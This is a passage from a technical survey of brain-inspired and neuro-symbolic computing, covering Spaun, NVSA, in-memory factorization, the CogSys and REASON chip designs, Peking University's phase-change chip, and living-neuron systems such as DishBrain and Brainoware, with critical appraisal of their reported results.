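The recovery is exact because (0, 1, 0) only moves the numbers to new positions. A more typical vector also mixes them. Binding (1, 2, 3) with (0.6, 0.8, 0) gives (3.0, 2.0, 3.4), and unbinding with (0.6, 0, 0.8) gives (3.4, 3.92, 4.44), a poor copy of the original. With vectors of several hundred random numbers, the errors behave like noise, and the result is still much more similar to the original vector than to any other.

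Spaun's designers avoided this error by choosing position vectors that have an exact inverse. But another source of noise remains, because Spaun stores a whole list as one sum. For the list 4, 3, 2, 6, the memory holds

$$\text{FOUR} \circledast P_1 + \text{THREE} \circledast P_2 + \text{TWO} \circledast P_3 + \text{SIX} \circledast P_4$$

where $P_1$ to $P_4$ are the positions. Unbinding $P_1$ gives FOUR plus three leftover terms that resemble no known symbol.

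A *clean-up memory* removes the noise by comparing the result with every known symbol and returning the most similar one. It measures similarity with the dot product, which multiplies two vectors number by number and adds up the results. For vectors of length 1, an identical pair scores 1, while two random vectors of 500 numbers typically score within about 0.04 of zero. The dot product is a weighted sum, so this step suits in-memory computing. Each extra item in a list adds noise, so recall gets worse as lists grow.

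The vectors for numbers are also related by design. TWO is ONE bound with a vector called ADDONE, THREE is TWO bound with ADDONE, and so on, so Spaun can count by repeatedly binding a number's vector with ADDONE.

Vision is the main part the team trained. A network learned from images to compress the 784 pixels of a digit into 50 numbers. Eliasmith calls such a compressed vector a *semantic pointer* because it stands in for a larger amount of data and similar images get similar vectors. Another connection turns the 50 numbers into a concept such as TWO.

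### How Spaun chooses its next action

All of Spaun's tasks use the same memories, visual system and arm, so something has to decide where information goes at each moment. Spaun does this with a model of the basal ganglia, structures deep in the brain that help to select actions. Stewart, Choo and Eliasmith (2012), in *Spaun*, describe the model as a set of if-then rules implemented in neurons. Each rule has a condition, such as "the visual area matches this vector", and an action, such as "send the contents of this memory to that area". The model applies the rules as follows:

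1. Neurons in one part, the striatum, measure how well each rule's condition matches what the other areas currently represent.
2. Another part, the internal globus pallidus, suppresses every rule except the best match.
3. The thalamus, which relays signals between brain areas, opens the connections that the winning rule needs.

To have Spaun recognise a handwritten 7, the experimenter shows it the images A, 1, [, 7 and ?, each for 150 milliseconds with a blank of the same length in between. The A triggers a rule that stores a question mark in the memory that records the current task. While that question mark is there, another rule replaces it with the next symbol, 1, which is the code for digit recognition. The bracket triggers a rule that opens the route into working memory, where Spaun stores the 7. The final question mark, together with the stored 1, triggers a rule that sends the 7 to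 the motor system, and the arm writes it.

Spaun can switch tasks without rewiring because the rules for every task are present from the start. Many tasks share rules and components. Leaving out the pattern-completion task would remove only 900 neurons, all in the basal ganglia and thalamus. A task that needed a new working memory would add about 200,000 neurons.

### The eight tasks

| Task | What Spaun does | Result | People |
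|---|---|---|---|
| Copy drawing | Reproduces a digit in the same handwriting | 20 sample drawings, no score | – |
| Digit recognition | Writes the digit it sees in its own handwriting | 94% correct | About 98% |
| Learning from reward | Finds which of three choices pays best | Follows the best choice as it changes twice in 60 trials | – |
| List memory | Repeats a list in order | Worse on long lists, best at the start and end | Same pattern |
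| Counting | Adds by counting up silently | 419 ms per count | 344 ± 135 ms per count |
| Question answering | Says which digit is in a position, or where a digit is | Best at the start and end of a list, no overall score | No data |
| Rapid variable creation | Infers a rule such as 0074 → 74 from examples | Answers within 150 ms of simulated time, no overall score | Within 2 seconds |
| Fluid reasoning | Completes a pattern such as 1 2 3; 5 6 7; 3 4 ? | 75% correct, adjusted to 88% | 89% |

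The fluid-reasoning task imitates Raven's Progressive Matrices, a standard intelligence test. People taking the Raven's test choose from eight answers, whereas Spaun has to produce its own. Spaun was right 75% of the time, but with only 40 runs, the 95% confidence interval is 60 to 88%. Eliasmith's team adjusted for the difference in format by assuming that whenever Spaun was wrong, it would have narrowed the eight options to two and guessed between them. This raises the score to 88% (75% + 25% × 0.5), which is generous. If Spaun had guessed from all eight, the adjusted score would be 78%.

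Spaun finds the pattern by unbinding each number from the next one. In 1 2 3 and 5 6 7, this gives ADDONE every time. Spaun averages the results, binds the average with FOUR and gets FIVE. This is a form of learning from a few examples that doesn't change any connection weights. But it works because the designers encoded the numbers so that every step up is the same vector. Spaun can find patterns in the order of numbers or in how many objects there are because its designers built in those relationships.

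The same method handles rapid variable creation. After seeing 0094 → 94, 0014 → 14 and 0024 → 24, Spaun has to answer 74 for 0074. The third digit acts as a variable because it can be any digit. Stewart and colleagues note that critics such as Gary Marcus and Ray Jackendoff had long considered tasks like this a problem for neural networks, and that Robert Hadley had argued that no neural model of the time could do this one as fast as people. Spaun was good evidence against the claim that networks of neurons cannot handle variables, but it left open whether a network could acquire this ability without people designing it in.

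### Spaun 2.0 and the speed of the simulation

Choo's *Spaun 2.0* describes a rebuilt version with about 6.6 million neurons that performs 12 tasks. It recognises 256 by 256 pixel colour images, and its arm adapts to unfamiliar forces. The whole model uses spiking neurons, whereas the 2012 version computed most of its visual system and a small part of its motor system by conventional means.

Spaun 2.0's most important addition is the ability to follow instructions. *General Instruction Following in a Large-Scale Biologically Plausible Brain Model* (Choo and Eliasmith, 2013) described an earlier model of 318,870 neurons that stored commands such as "if you see a 1, push button A" as neural activity. An experimenter could therefore give it a new rule without changing its connections. Spaun 2.0 can chain such instructions. In one demonstration it inferred that 1 → 3 and 2 → 4 both mean "add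 two", then added two to every number in another list. Eliasmith counts instruction following as one task, although it allows many combinations. It is the closest Spaun comes to handling tasks its builders did not individually prepare, but every instruction must use a small set of operations they supplied.

The original Spaun took about 2.5 hours to simulate one second on a computer cluster, or 9,000 times slower than real time. Later software from the group ran models of this size at least 50 times faster on inexpensive processors. At that rate, a simulated second would take about three minutes.

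Manchester's SpiNNaker machine seemed well suited to running Spaun in real time. Slides published by BCS (2013), the British professional body for computing, estimate that Spaun's neurons fire about 100 times a second and have about 500 inputs each. That makes

$$2.5 \text{ million} \times 100 \times 500 = 125 \text{ billion}$$

connection events per second. One SpiNNaker processor could handle 5 million, so Spaun would need 25,000 processors, or about 30 circuit boards.

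That estimate was too optimistic. In *Real time Spaun on SpiNNaker*, Mundy found that networks built with the Neural Engineering Framework map poorly to the machine, and that Spaun would have used a vast portion of it and still run slower than a brain. Mundy cut the number of processors needed for one core component to a twentieth, reduced the traffic between processors and shrank the tables that direct that traffic. These changes made real-time simulation feasible.

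The framework provides one way to reduce the computation a simulation needs. If one group of 1,000 neurons sends a vector of 50 numbers to another group of the same size, there are a million connections between them. Each connection's weight is the product of a decoding weight and a preferred direction, so a simulator can decode the 50 numbers from the first group's spikes, send those numbers instead of the spikes, and encode them in the spiking of the second group. This takes 100,000 stored values instead of a million.

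Like the Tianjic bicycle's networks, Spaun does not depend on special hardware, so it is evidence only about designed structure.

### How general is it?

Most neural models in 2012 did one task, but Spaun could do eight, in any order, using one eye and one arm. It also coped with some invalid input. When asked which digit was in position zero of a list, for example, it gave no answer and went on normally to the next task.

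Eliasmith and colleagues acknowledge that Spaun is "unable to learn completely new tasks", so it is far from general AI. Its concepts are mostly the digits from 0 to 9, and it cannot move its eye or direct its attention. They argue that the same methods could build a larger model with more concepts and brain areas, and they know of no limit in principle, though they don't expect the work to be easy. Spaun 2.0 supports their argument for vision, where the model went from digits to 1,000 categories of image. Adding abilities by hand seems harder, since Choo reportedly advised anyone whose new task needed a new module to rebuild Spaun rather than edit its code.

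Another objection is that a brain learns its connections, whereas the team calculated most of Spaun's. They reply in the supplement that a biologically plausible rule could learn every element of the model, and that they calculated the weights to save computing time. But the rule needs an error signal, and they admit that generating the right signals for a structure as complex as Spaun is still a significant challenge. They had also not fully explored how much harder learning becomes as the vectors get larger. So their reply shows that the parts can be learned one at a time if the error signal is based on what each part should do, which means people would still have to design the parts.

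Eliasmith's team argue that building a model part by part through training would miss the harder problem of how a brain keeps learning while it is already doing many other things. Spaun does this on a small scale in its reward task, where connection weights change while the model runs without hurting performance on the other seven tasks. This is useful evidence about catastrophic forgetting, but the changes only affect which of three known actions Spaun prefers.

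Joffe and Eliasmith (2025) applied vector symbols to a much harder test in *Vector Symbolic Algebras for the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus*. The test, ARC-AGI-1, is a set of puzzles in which the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, infers the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Joffe and Eliasmith's program describes each object by its colour, centre and shape, all stored as vectors. It then searches for a rule using 11 operations that they wrote, such as recolouring an object or moving it until it touches something.

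The program solved 10.8% of the public training puzzles and 3.0% of the harder evaluation puzzles, compared with an estimated 85% for people. On a simplified one-dimensional version, it scored 83.1%, beating GPT-4 with a tiny fraction of the computation. Joffe and Eliasmith believe that a complete model of intelligence needs both neural and symbolic elements, and they cite the weakness of language models on ARC-AGI as a sign of fundamental problems. That argument now looks weak, given how well GPT-6 Astra did on ARC-AGI-3, a later test in the series. Vector symbols may still help a system learn from less data, but these results show this only on simple puzzles.

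Researchers still use the framework to model particular abilities. *A Spiking Neural Model of the Mental Lexicon* (2026) describes a model of how people store and retrieve words, and distinguishes the model's calculated weights from associations learned through experience. Its companion, *From syllable representation via gesture generation to articulation* (2026), covers the movements that produce speech and cites Spaun as a precedent. The two models share words but do not yet run as one continuous system, and the companion paper proposes connecting them as one of the next steps.

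## Chips that run neural networks and designed algorithms together

Spaun showed that networks of neurons can carry out symbolic rules, but people had to work out most of its connections. Hersche, Zeqiri and colleagues (2022), at IBM Research in Zurich and ETH Zurich, tried a simpler division of labour in *A Neuro-vector-symbolic Architecture for Solving Raven's Progressive Matrices*. In their system, NVSA, a neural network learns to interpret images, a fixed set of rules does the reasoning, and vector symbols like Spaun's connect the two. NVSA ran as software on ordinary processors, but engineers have since designed chips for programs of this kind. These chips are closer to the original idea of a hybrid than Tianjic or Loihi 2, because their circuits support an explicit algorithm as well as a network.

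### One puzzle, from image to answer

A Raven's puzzle is a 3-by-3 grid of panels containing shapes. The last panel is blank, and the solver picks the missing one from eight candidates. In the RAVEN dataset, the five attributes that matter are the position, number, type, size and colour of the shapes. Each attribute follows one of four rules along the rows. It stays constant, goes up or down in steps, has a third value that is the sum or difference of the first two, or takes the same three values in each row in a different order.

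Suppose the panels in the top row contain 2, 3 and 5 shapes, those in the middle row contain 1, 3 and 4, and those in the bottom row contain 2, 4 and an unknown number. NVSA solves the puzzle like this:

1. A neural network turns the image of each panel into a vector of 512 numbers.
2. NVSA compares that vector with a stored vector for every possible object. There are 5 types, 6 sizes, 10 colours and 22 positions, so it makes 5 × 6 × 10 × 22 = 6,600 comparisons. The results give probabilities for each attribute, such as a 95% chance that the panel has two shapes.
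3. It turns these probabilities into a second kind of vector, suited to arithmetic.
4. It tests every rule on the top two rows. To test addition, it binds the vectors of the first two panels and compares the result with the third.
5. It applies the most probable rule to the bottom row and predicts six shapes.
6. After doing the same for the other attributes, it chooses the candidate closest to its predictions.

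Each stored vector in step 2 binds an object's attributes together, for the same reason that Spaun binds list items to their positions. A plain sum of the attributes would be the same for a red square and a blue triangle as for a red triangle and a blue square.

The vectors for arithmetic consist of blocks with a single 1 in each. Binding two of them adds the places of their 1s, block by block, and wraps round at the end of the block. With blocks of ten places, numbered from 0, the numbers could look like this:

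| Number of shapes | Place of the 1 in the first block | Place of the 1 in the second block |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 7 |
| 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 3 | 9 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 8 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 6 | 8 | 2 |

Binding 2 and 3 gives 6 + 9 = 15, which wraps round to 5, and 4 + 1 = 5. The result is the vector for 5, so the top row fits the addition rule. Binding 2 and 4 gives the vector for 6, which is the answer.

The same operation handles uncertainty. If the network assigns a 90% probability to a panel having two shapes and 10% to it having three, NVSA adds the two vectors in those proportions. Binding this mixture with the vector for three gives 90% of the vector for five and 10% of the vector for six in one step, whereas a conventional program would have to work through the possibilities separately.

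### Accuracy and speed

Hersche and colleagues compared NVSA with SCL, a purely neural system, and PrAE, an earlier neuro-symbolic one:

| | RAVEN | I-RAVEN |
|---|---|---|
| NVSA | 87.7% | 88.1% |
| SCL | 87.2% | 83.9% |
| PrAE | 60.3% | 71.1% |

I-RAVEN is a fairer test than RAVEN, whose wrong answers contain a pattern that gives away the right one. One neural network did better on RAVEN when given only the eight candidate answers than when also given the puzzle. Most of the neural networks that Hersche and colleagues considered scored below 50% on I-RAVEN, which lacks this pattern. NVSA could not use the pattern because it predicts the missing panel before it processes the candidates. This is good evidence that designed structure can keep a system from learning such shortcuts, at least where people already know the right rules.

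NVSA is fast because it avoids a search. When a panel can hold up to nine shapes in a grid, there are 511 ways to fill it, and the rule that each row has the same three arrangements has about 265 million versions. Given the correct attributes of every shape, the PrAE program took 15,408 minutes, almost 11 days, to solve 2,000 such puzzles by checking all the possibilities. NVSA took 63 minutes and was almost as accurate (96.9% against 97.5%). Hersche and colleagues report this as a 244-fold speed-up, but PrAE normally restricts its search and takes 648 minutes, about ten times as long as NVSA.

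*Towards Efficient Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports a much higher score for NVSA, 98.8%, compared with 84.4% for people and 89.0% for GPT-4. The difference from 88% probably comes from the training. Hersche and colleagues describe a version in which the vision network learns from the correct attributes of every shape, which is easier than learning from the answers and rules alone.

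GPT-4's score is arguably more impressive than NVSA's, since nobody built GPT-4 for Raven's puzzles or gave it the puzzles' four rules. GPT-4 is also an old model, released in 2023. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3, a different test, make it doubtful that NVSA would keep its ten-point lead over a current model.

### A search that benefits from noise

NVSA's list of 6,600 objects is manageable, but another attribute with ten values would lengthen it to 66,000. Langenegger, Karunaratne and colleagues (2022), in *In-memory factorization of holographic perceptual representations*, avoid the list by searching for the attributes that make up an object. They need only one vector for each attribute value, or 5 + 6 + 10 + 22 = 43 vectors for these puzzles.

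The search starts with a guess for every attribute and improves the guesses in turn. To improve the guess for colour, for example, it

- unbinds the current guesses for type, size and position from the object's vector, which would leave exactly the colour if they were all correct,
- compares what is left with every colour vector,
- discards the weak matches, and
- adds up the remaining colour vectors in proportion to how well they match.

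The result is the new guess for colour. The search ends when one match is strong enough.

This method can fail on an exact computer, which will repeat the same sequence of guesses forever if it ever returns to an earlier combination. Langenegger and colleagues prevented this by running the comparisons and sums on two IBM chips that compute inside phase-change memory. The material in these memory devices never settles into exactly the same state twice, and each reading also varies slightly. The same guesses therefore give slightly different matches the next time, which lets the search escape from a loop.

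They tested the chips on vectors with three attributes of 256 possible values each, which makes 16.8 million combinations. The original form of the search, without noise or the step that discards weak matches, solved none of 5,000 problems. The chips solved 99.71%, after 3,312 rounds on average. Each round makes 3 × 256 = 768 comparisons, so the average search took about 2.5 million comparisons, roughly a seventh of the number needed to check every combination. The chips also identified the attributes correctly in 99.42% of 1,000 RAVEN images, after a neural network had turned the images into vectors.

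An exact digital version that did discard weak matches solved 95.76%. The difference of four percentage points shows that noise helps, but not that it has to come from phase-change memory. Langenegger and colleagues simulated the method in software by adding random numbers, and a digital chip could do the same. The memory devices have the advantage of supplying the noise without extra computation.

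Both memory chips in the test system are real, but an ordinary computer did the unbinding and discarded the weak matches. The energy figure of 33.1 microjoules per search, 12.2 times less than a digital chip would use, is an estimate for a larger custom chip that the team did not build.

### Why GPUs run these programs badly

Wan and colleagues (2024) profiled seven neuro-symbolic programs, including NVSA, and found that the programs use ordinary processors and GPUs inefficiently. Two later papers each present a chip design along with more detailed measurements. *CogSys* (Wan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) covers programs that use vector symbols, and *REASON* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) covers programs that use logic and probability.

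| Operation on a GPU | Use of arithmetic units | Use of memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|
| Neural: matrix multiplication (CogSys study) | 90.1% | 14.9% |
| Symbolic: vector arithmetic (CogSys study) | 5.9% | 90.9% |
| Neural: matrix multiplication (REASON study) | 98.4% | 39.8% |
| Symbolic: logic (REASON study) | 29.3% | 70.3% |

In NVSA, the symbolic part accounts for 19% of the arithmetic but 87% of the running time, so it takes about 29 times as long per operation as the neural part.

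Multiplying two vectors number by number uses each number only once after fetching it from memory, whereas a matrix multiplication uses each one many times. The arithmetic units therefore spend most of the vector multiplication waiting for data, which is the von Neumann bottleneck again. Logic is also slow on a GPU because the GPU runs threads in groups that move in step. If a test sends some threads in a group one way and the rest another, the group has to go through both branches in turn. The symbolic part also often needs the network's output before it can start, and then the two cannot run at the same time on one puzzle.

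These measurements are the best argument in this field for new hardware, because they show a specific mismatch between GPUs and the programs. But they do not show that the programs need new hardware to work, since every program ran on a GPU.

### CogSys and REASON

The CogSys design has 16,384 small processing elements that can switch between matrix multiplication and binding by circular convolution. In binding mode, one vector stays in place while the other moves past it one number at a time, so each number in one is multiplied by every number in the other without the chip storing shifted copies. For vectors of 1,024 numbers, a GPU that treats binding as a matrix operation first has to fill a table with more than a million entries. The GPU then does about 2 operations for each number it moves, compared with about 680 on CogSys. A GPU could also bind long vectors with the fast Fourier transform,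 which takes far fewer steps, so this comparison may understate GPU performance. CogSys also uses some of its elements for the symbolic part of one puzzle while others process the images of the next.

REASON leaves the neural network to a GPU and adds a co-processor for logic and probability. A typical job is to find values that make a set of statements true. Suppose the statements are "A or B", "not B, or C" and "not B, or not C". The solver might try making A false:

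1. "A or B" now forces B to be true.
2. "Not B, or C" then forces C to be true.
3. "Not B, or not C" forces C to be false, which is a contradiction.
4. The solver undoes its choice and concludes that A must be true.

REASON arranges its processing elements as a tree. Each choice travels down the branches to the elements that check the statements, and the consequences travel back up. When a contradiction arrives, the chip drops all the consequences still in the queue, because they depend on a choice it has just rejected.

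Wan and colleagues laid out complete circuits for CogSys and REASON in a 28-nanometre process and simulated their performance, but neither design exists as a chip. In the simulations, CogSys solved a reasoning puzzle in 0.3 seconds at 1.48 watts, and REASON finished a task in 0.8 seconds at 2.12 watts.

| | CogSys (simulated) | REASON (simulated) |
|---|---|---|
| Speed against a small GPU board | 57 to 91 times as fast | 51 times as fast |
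| Speed against a desktop GPU | about 4 times as fast | 12 times as fast |
| Speed against NVIDIA's A100, a data-centre GPU | 1.43 times as fast | 1.60 times as fast |
| Energy efficiency against the A100 | 241 times better | 268 times better |

The speed advantage almost disappears against the A100, a much larger GPU, so the designs would mainly suit robots and other devices that cannot carry one.

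The energy figures also need care. CogSys's factor of 241 is its speed-up of 1.43 multiplied by the ratio of the GPU's power to its own, 250 watts to 1.48. CogSys appears to assume that the GPU draws full power throughout, even while its arithmetic units are mostly waiting, since 250 watts is the maximum rated power of one version of the A100. The 1.48 watts appears to leave out the external memory, which has to deliver 700 gigabytes per second.

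The larger speed-ups reported for REASON are hard to reconcile with the team's own measurements. Wan and colleagues found that when AlphaGeometry, a Google DeepMind program that proves geometry theorems, runs on a GPU, its language model takes 36% of the time. If that part stays on a GPU of the same speed, even an instantaneous co-processor would make the program only 2.8 times as fast (1 / 0.36). The speed-ups of 12 and 51 times therefore presumably apply to the logic and probability calculations that REASON takes over, although the team presents them as results for the whole program.

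### Peking University's equation solver

A team led by Yang Yuchao of Peking University did build a chip that combines a neural network with a designed algorithm, and described it in *Science* in July 2026. The algorithm solves differential equations, which describe how something changes from moment to moment. In a *neural dynamical system*, a learned network supplies the rate of change, and the solver uses it to work out what happens next:

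$$x_{\text{new}} = x + h\,f(x)$$

Here $x$ is the current state, $f$ is the network and $h$ is the step size. The solver has to keep adjusting $h$ because large steps give inaccurate results and small ones take too long.

One common way to choose a step size is to take the step once in full and once as two halves, then compare the results. If the rate of change equals $x$ and $x$ starts at 1, a full step of 0.5 gives 1.5 and two half steps give 1.5625. The difference of 0.0625 is too large if the permitted error is 0.01. A step of 0.1 gives 1.1 and 1.1025, which is close enough. On a conventional processor, each attempt requires more arithmetic and more memory traffic.

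The Peking University chip uses the physics of its memory to carry out this search. The electrical conductance of a phase-change device drifts after it is set. According to the Xinhua report *首款神经动力学芯片问世 有助于脑机接口等技术发展* (新华网, 2026), engineers had considered this drift a defect, but it is predictable within a certain period. The team stores the step size as a conductance and uses the drift to search for a suitable value, according to *较GPU提速高达478.18倍，首款毫秒级神经动力学芯片问世* (刁, 2026). Other phase-change devices hold the network's weights and compute its weighted sums. The memory for both jobs covers 0.28 square millimetres.

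*A sub–10-millisecond neural dynamical system based on phase-change memristors* (2026) reports that one iteration takes 2.12 milliseconds with an error tolerance of one ten-millionth. The paper reports that this is 3.8 to 36 times as fast as the best specialised hardware for neural dynamical systems, at a twelfth to a twenty-fifth of the power. The team obtained the better-known figure, a speed-up of 50 to 478 times over an A100, from a mixture of hardware measurements and simulations.

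All the comparisons with the A100 come from one kind of task, reconstructing the folded surface of a brain in three dimensions. Chik (2026), in *Chinese team's brain-mimicking chip 'up to 478 times faster than Nvidia GPU'*, reports that the chip does this in under half a second. That could be very useful in an operating theatre, but it is weak evidence of how the chip would perform on other equations and no evidence of how it would handle reasoning or language.

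The chip described in Peking University's *PKU-led research team develops world's first chip matching speed of human brain* (2026) matches the brain only in that it completes a step in milliseconds, about the timescale on which neurons fire. It computes the shape of a brain and does not imitate what a brain does, though the title could be read as a much grander claim.

### The Reasoning Unit

The most direct claim to general AI comes from a proposal with no chip at all. Singh and Kothari (2025), in *Augmenting Von Neumann's Architecture for an Intelligent Future*, want to add a "Reasoning Unit" to the standard computer design to give it "native artificial general intelligence capabilities". The unit would work beside the main processor and carry out six new instructions:

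| Instruction | What it would do |
|---|---|
| PERCEIVE | Take in sensor data and filter it for relevance |
| INFER | Apply rules to stored knowledge |
| UNIFY | Match symbolic patterns and fill in their variables |
| PLAN | Search for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal |
| BELIEVE | Update beliefs and detect contradictions |
| COMMIT | Check an action's preconditions, then carry it out |

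Singh and Kothari specify 16 registers for beliefs, 8 for goals, 4 for context and 8 for actions. They also list the cache sizes and the changes an operating system would need. The unit would query a language model for problems that rules handle badly.

The paper says the chip would make a million inferences per second in each processing lane and use 15 watts at 2 GHz, but it doesn't explain how these figures were obtained. It reports no prototype, simulation or measurement. It suggests several good tests, such as tracing risk factors for a disease through a network of 100,000 facts, but gives no results for any of them.

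The larger problem is that the instructions name abilities without explaining how to achieve them. An ordinary processor can already apply rules and search for plans, so a special instruction could only make these operations faster. PERCEIVE is harder, because deciding what is relevant in a stream of sensor data is a large part of intelligence, and the proposal leaves this to relevance models that somebody else has to provide. Singh and Kothari expect general AI to emerge in the final stage of the development plan, once the other parts work together, but they offer no evidence that it would.

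### Breadth as well as speed

The systems differ a great deal in how much of them exists:

| System | What exists | Task | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVSA | Software on ordinary processors | Raven's puzzles | 88.1% on I-RAVEN |
| In-memory factorizer | Two fabricated chips and a host computer | Finding the attributes in a vector | 99.71% correct; energy estimated |
| CogSys | Circuit layout and simulation | Visual reasoning puzzles | 0.3 s per puzzle, simulated |
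| REASON | Circuit layout and simulation, for use with a GPU | Logic and probability in six programs | 0.8 s per task, simulated |
| Peking University's chip | Fabricated chip | Reconstructing brain surfaces | 2.12 ms per iteration; comparison with GPU partly simulated |
| Reasoning Unit | Written specification | None | None |

REASON has the best claim to handling a wide range of tasks. Its team tested it on ten datasets, including olympiad mathematics, text generation and the detection of unsafe requests. But these tests used six separate programs, each with its own network and rules, and none could take over another's task. A chip that can run all six is more versatile than one that can run only NVSA, though less versatile than a GPU.

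Hersche and colleagues tested NVSA on pairings of rule and attribute that they had withheld from its training, such as the constant rule applied to the type of shape. It handled these pairings much better than two earlier neural networks did. But the standard version could not recognise an object whose combination of attributes was missing from its training, even when each attribute had appeared there separately. A different encoding raised its accuracy on such objects to at most 72%. People also wrote all of NVSA's rules, so a person would have to add a fifth kind of rule before it could solve a puzzle that used one.

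Faster hardware could make these programs more capable. The number of possibilities in a logical search can grow exponentially with the size of the problem, so a faster chip might solve some problems that a GPU would have to abandon. Wan and colleagues report that language models with symbolic modules beat plain language models of similar size on reasoning tasks, which suggests that such searches can be worth running. In tests, however, the CogSys and REASON designs finished the same problems sooner, with almost exactly the same accuracy as before.

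## Living neurons connected to computers

All the machines described so far imitate neurons in silicon or software. Some groups instead grow real neurons on a chip and connect them to a computer. The living cells are the neural substrate, and ordinary software is the designed structure. The software turns a task into electrical pulses, treats the cells' activity as actions and delivers feedback.

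Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues (2022), in *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience*, used a system of this kind called DishBrain to play a simplified version of the video game Pong. They suggested that, in theory, general intelligence made from living neurons could arrive before general AI, because biological systems are efficient and have the advantage of evolution.

### The loop between cells and software

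DishBrain used about 800,000 cells from the cortex of mouse embryos, or about a million human cells grown from stem cells. The cells formed a single layer on a chip with 26,000 electrodes, and the system recorded from 1,024 of them. In Pong, the player moves a paddle up and down to hit a ball. Each round of the loop had four steps:

1. *Encoding.* The software sent pulses to one of eight electrodes, depending on the ball's height. The pulses came 4 times a second when the ball was far away and up to 40 times a second as it approached.
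2. *Recording.* The electrodes picked up the cells' spikes, and the software counted them every 10 milliseconds.
3. *Decoding.* Spikes in some areas of the chip counted as "up" and spikes in others as "down". The paddle moved in whichever direction had more activity.
4. *Feedback.* After a hit, all eight electrodes gave the same regular burst for a tenth of a second. After a miss, they gave random pulses at twice the voltage for four seconds. The game then paused and restarted with the ball moving in a random direction.

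The software adjusted for areas that were naturally more active, but it did not learn to play, so any lasting improvement had to come from the cells.

### How much the cultures improved

Kagan and colleagues compared the first 5 minutes of each 20-minute session with the last 15. Both mouse and human cultures hit the ball more times per rally in the later period. Three sets of controls did not improve: chips without cells, live cultures that received no stimulation, and a simulated paddle that moved at random. The human cells began worse than the chips without cells and finished slightly ahead of the mouse cells.

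The paper's test statistics imply that mouse cells improved by an average of about 0.6 standard deviations and human cells by about 0.9, where the standard deviation is that of the change across sessions. This is a clear effect, but the 138 human sessions came from only 11 cultures. Sessions with the same culture are probably similar, so the evidence is weaker than the number of sessions suggests.

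The cultures still played badly. *Dynamic Network Plasticity and Sample Efficiency in Biological Neural Cultures* (Khajehnejad, Habibollahi and colleagues, 2025) reports that a culture played about 69 rallies in 20 minutes, or one every 17 seconds. The random pulses and the pause took up 8 of those seconds, so the ball was in play for only about 9. The cultures also seemed to relearn the game in every session, and Kagan and colleagues found no robust learning from one day to the next.

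Khajehnejad and colleagues gave three standard learning algorithms the same amount of practice as the cultures, 70 rallies, and the cultures ended up with more hits per rally than any of the algorithms. This is some evidence that living neurons can learn from less data, which would matter if a shortage of data were holding back general AI. But 70 rallies is very little for algorithms that start from random weights. In the version that used images, the algorithms received only the difference between successive frames, and the team acknowledges that this noticeably lowered the algorithms' performance. Algorithms can do much better with more practice. Google DeepMind's had mastered Pong many years before the DishBrain paper came out, as Scientific American noted at the time.

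### Random pulses as punishment

DishBrain's feedback is based on the *free energy principle*, a theory associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston, who co-wrote the paper. According to the theory, a living system has an internal model of its surroundings and tries to minimise surprise, roughly the gap between what the model predicts and what happens. It can do this by improving the model or by acting to make its surroundings more predictable. A culture cannot predict random pulses, so it can avoid the surprise only by hitting the ball. In Scientific American's *Human neurons on a chip learned to play Doom*, Kagan compares the random pulses to reaching for a can of drink that sometimes turns into a chicken and sometimes into a firework.

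The team tested the theory by changing the feedback. Only cultures with the usual feedback improved significantly during a session. A second group received no feedback pulses, but the game still restarted after a miss. In a third group, the ball bounced after a miss and play continued. The second group did better than the third. The theory predicts this because a restart in a random direction is harder to predict than a bounce.

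Another result fits less well with the theory, which led the team to expect that surprise would make the cells' activity more disordered. Random pulses did increase the disorder, but silence increased it more, even though the cultures learned less from silence. Kagan and colleagues call their findings supportive but not conclusive. They also mention a simpler explanation that would not require the cells to predict anything. Rapid, regular pulses may strengthen existing connections, while random ones may disrupt them.

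### What counts as learning, and as sentience

The NESS (2022), an American sceptics' society, objected that "Pong" was only a label, because the same pulses and spikes could have been displayed as hundreds of other games. This is true, but the label does not affect whether feedback changed the cells' responses. The objection still shows how much of the game took place in the software, which reduced a moving ball to one electrode and one frequency.

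In *Electro-active polymer hydrogels exhibit emergent memory*, Strong, Holderbaum and Hayashi connected a non-living gel to a simulated game of Pong, and the gel's play also improved. The movement of charged particles in the gel preserved a trace of the ball's path. According to Physics World, the researchers claim to have shown memory but not yet learning. Better play is therefore not enough to prove learning. There is additional evidence for learning in DishBrain, because the cultures' improvement depended on the feedback and electrically inactive kidney cells did not improve.

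In *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish* (2023), thirty scientists, including Balci and Ben Hamed, disputed the paper's central claim that a layer of neurons had shown "intelligent and sentient behavior". Tara Spires-Jones similarly told the Science Media Centre (2022) that the results were interesting and important but were "simple" circuit responses.

Kagan, Razi and colleagues (2023) replied in *Scientific communication and the semantics of sentience* that they had intended "sentience" to be "deflationary". They added that their use of "intelligence" fits many existing definitions, and proposed that future papers include glossaries. The original paper defined sentience as being responsive to sensory impressions through adaptive internal processes, so calling DishBrain sentient in this sense does not imply that it feels anything. But most people understand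 sentience as the capacity to feel, so the critics were right that the title was misleading.

### Brainoware

Hongwei Cai, Feng Guo and colleagues described a different approach, Brainoware, in *Nature Electronics* in December 2023. It uses brain organoids, small pieces of brain-like tissue grown in a laboratory (Tozer 2024, *'Biocomputer' combines brain tissue with silicon hardware*). Guo explains that conventional hardware supplies the inputs and reads the outputs, and that researchers train the output layer to interpret the organoid's activity. This arrangement is called *reservoir computing*.

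The organoid helps if its response makes the inputs easier to tell apart. For example, suppose a program has to detect when either of two signals arrives without the other. No weighted sum of the two signals can separate those cases from "both" and "neither" with a single threshold. But an organoid might respond like this:

| Input | Spikes at electrode 1 | Spikes at electrode 2 | First count minus twice the second |
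|---|---|---|---|
| Neither signal | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One signal | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Both signals | 20 | 10 | 0 |

The output layer now needs only a weighted sum to find the answer. The organoid does not have to know what the task is.

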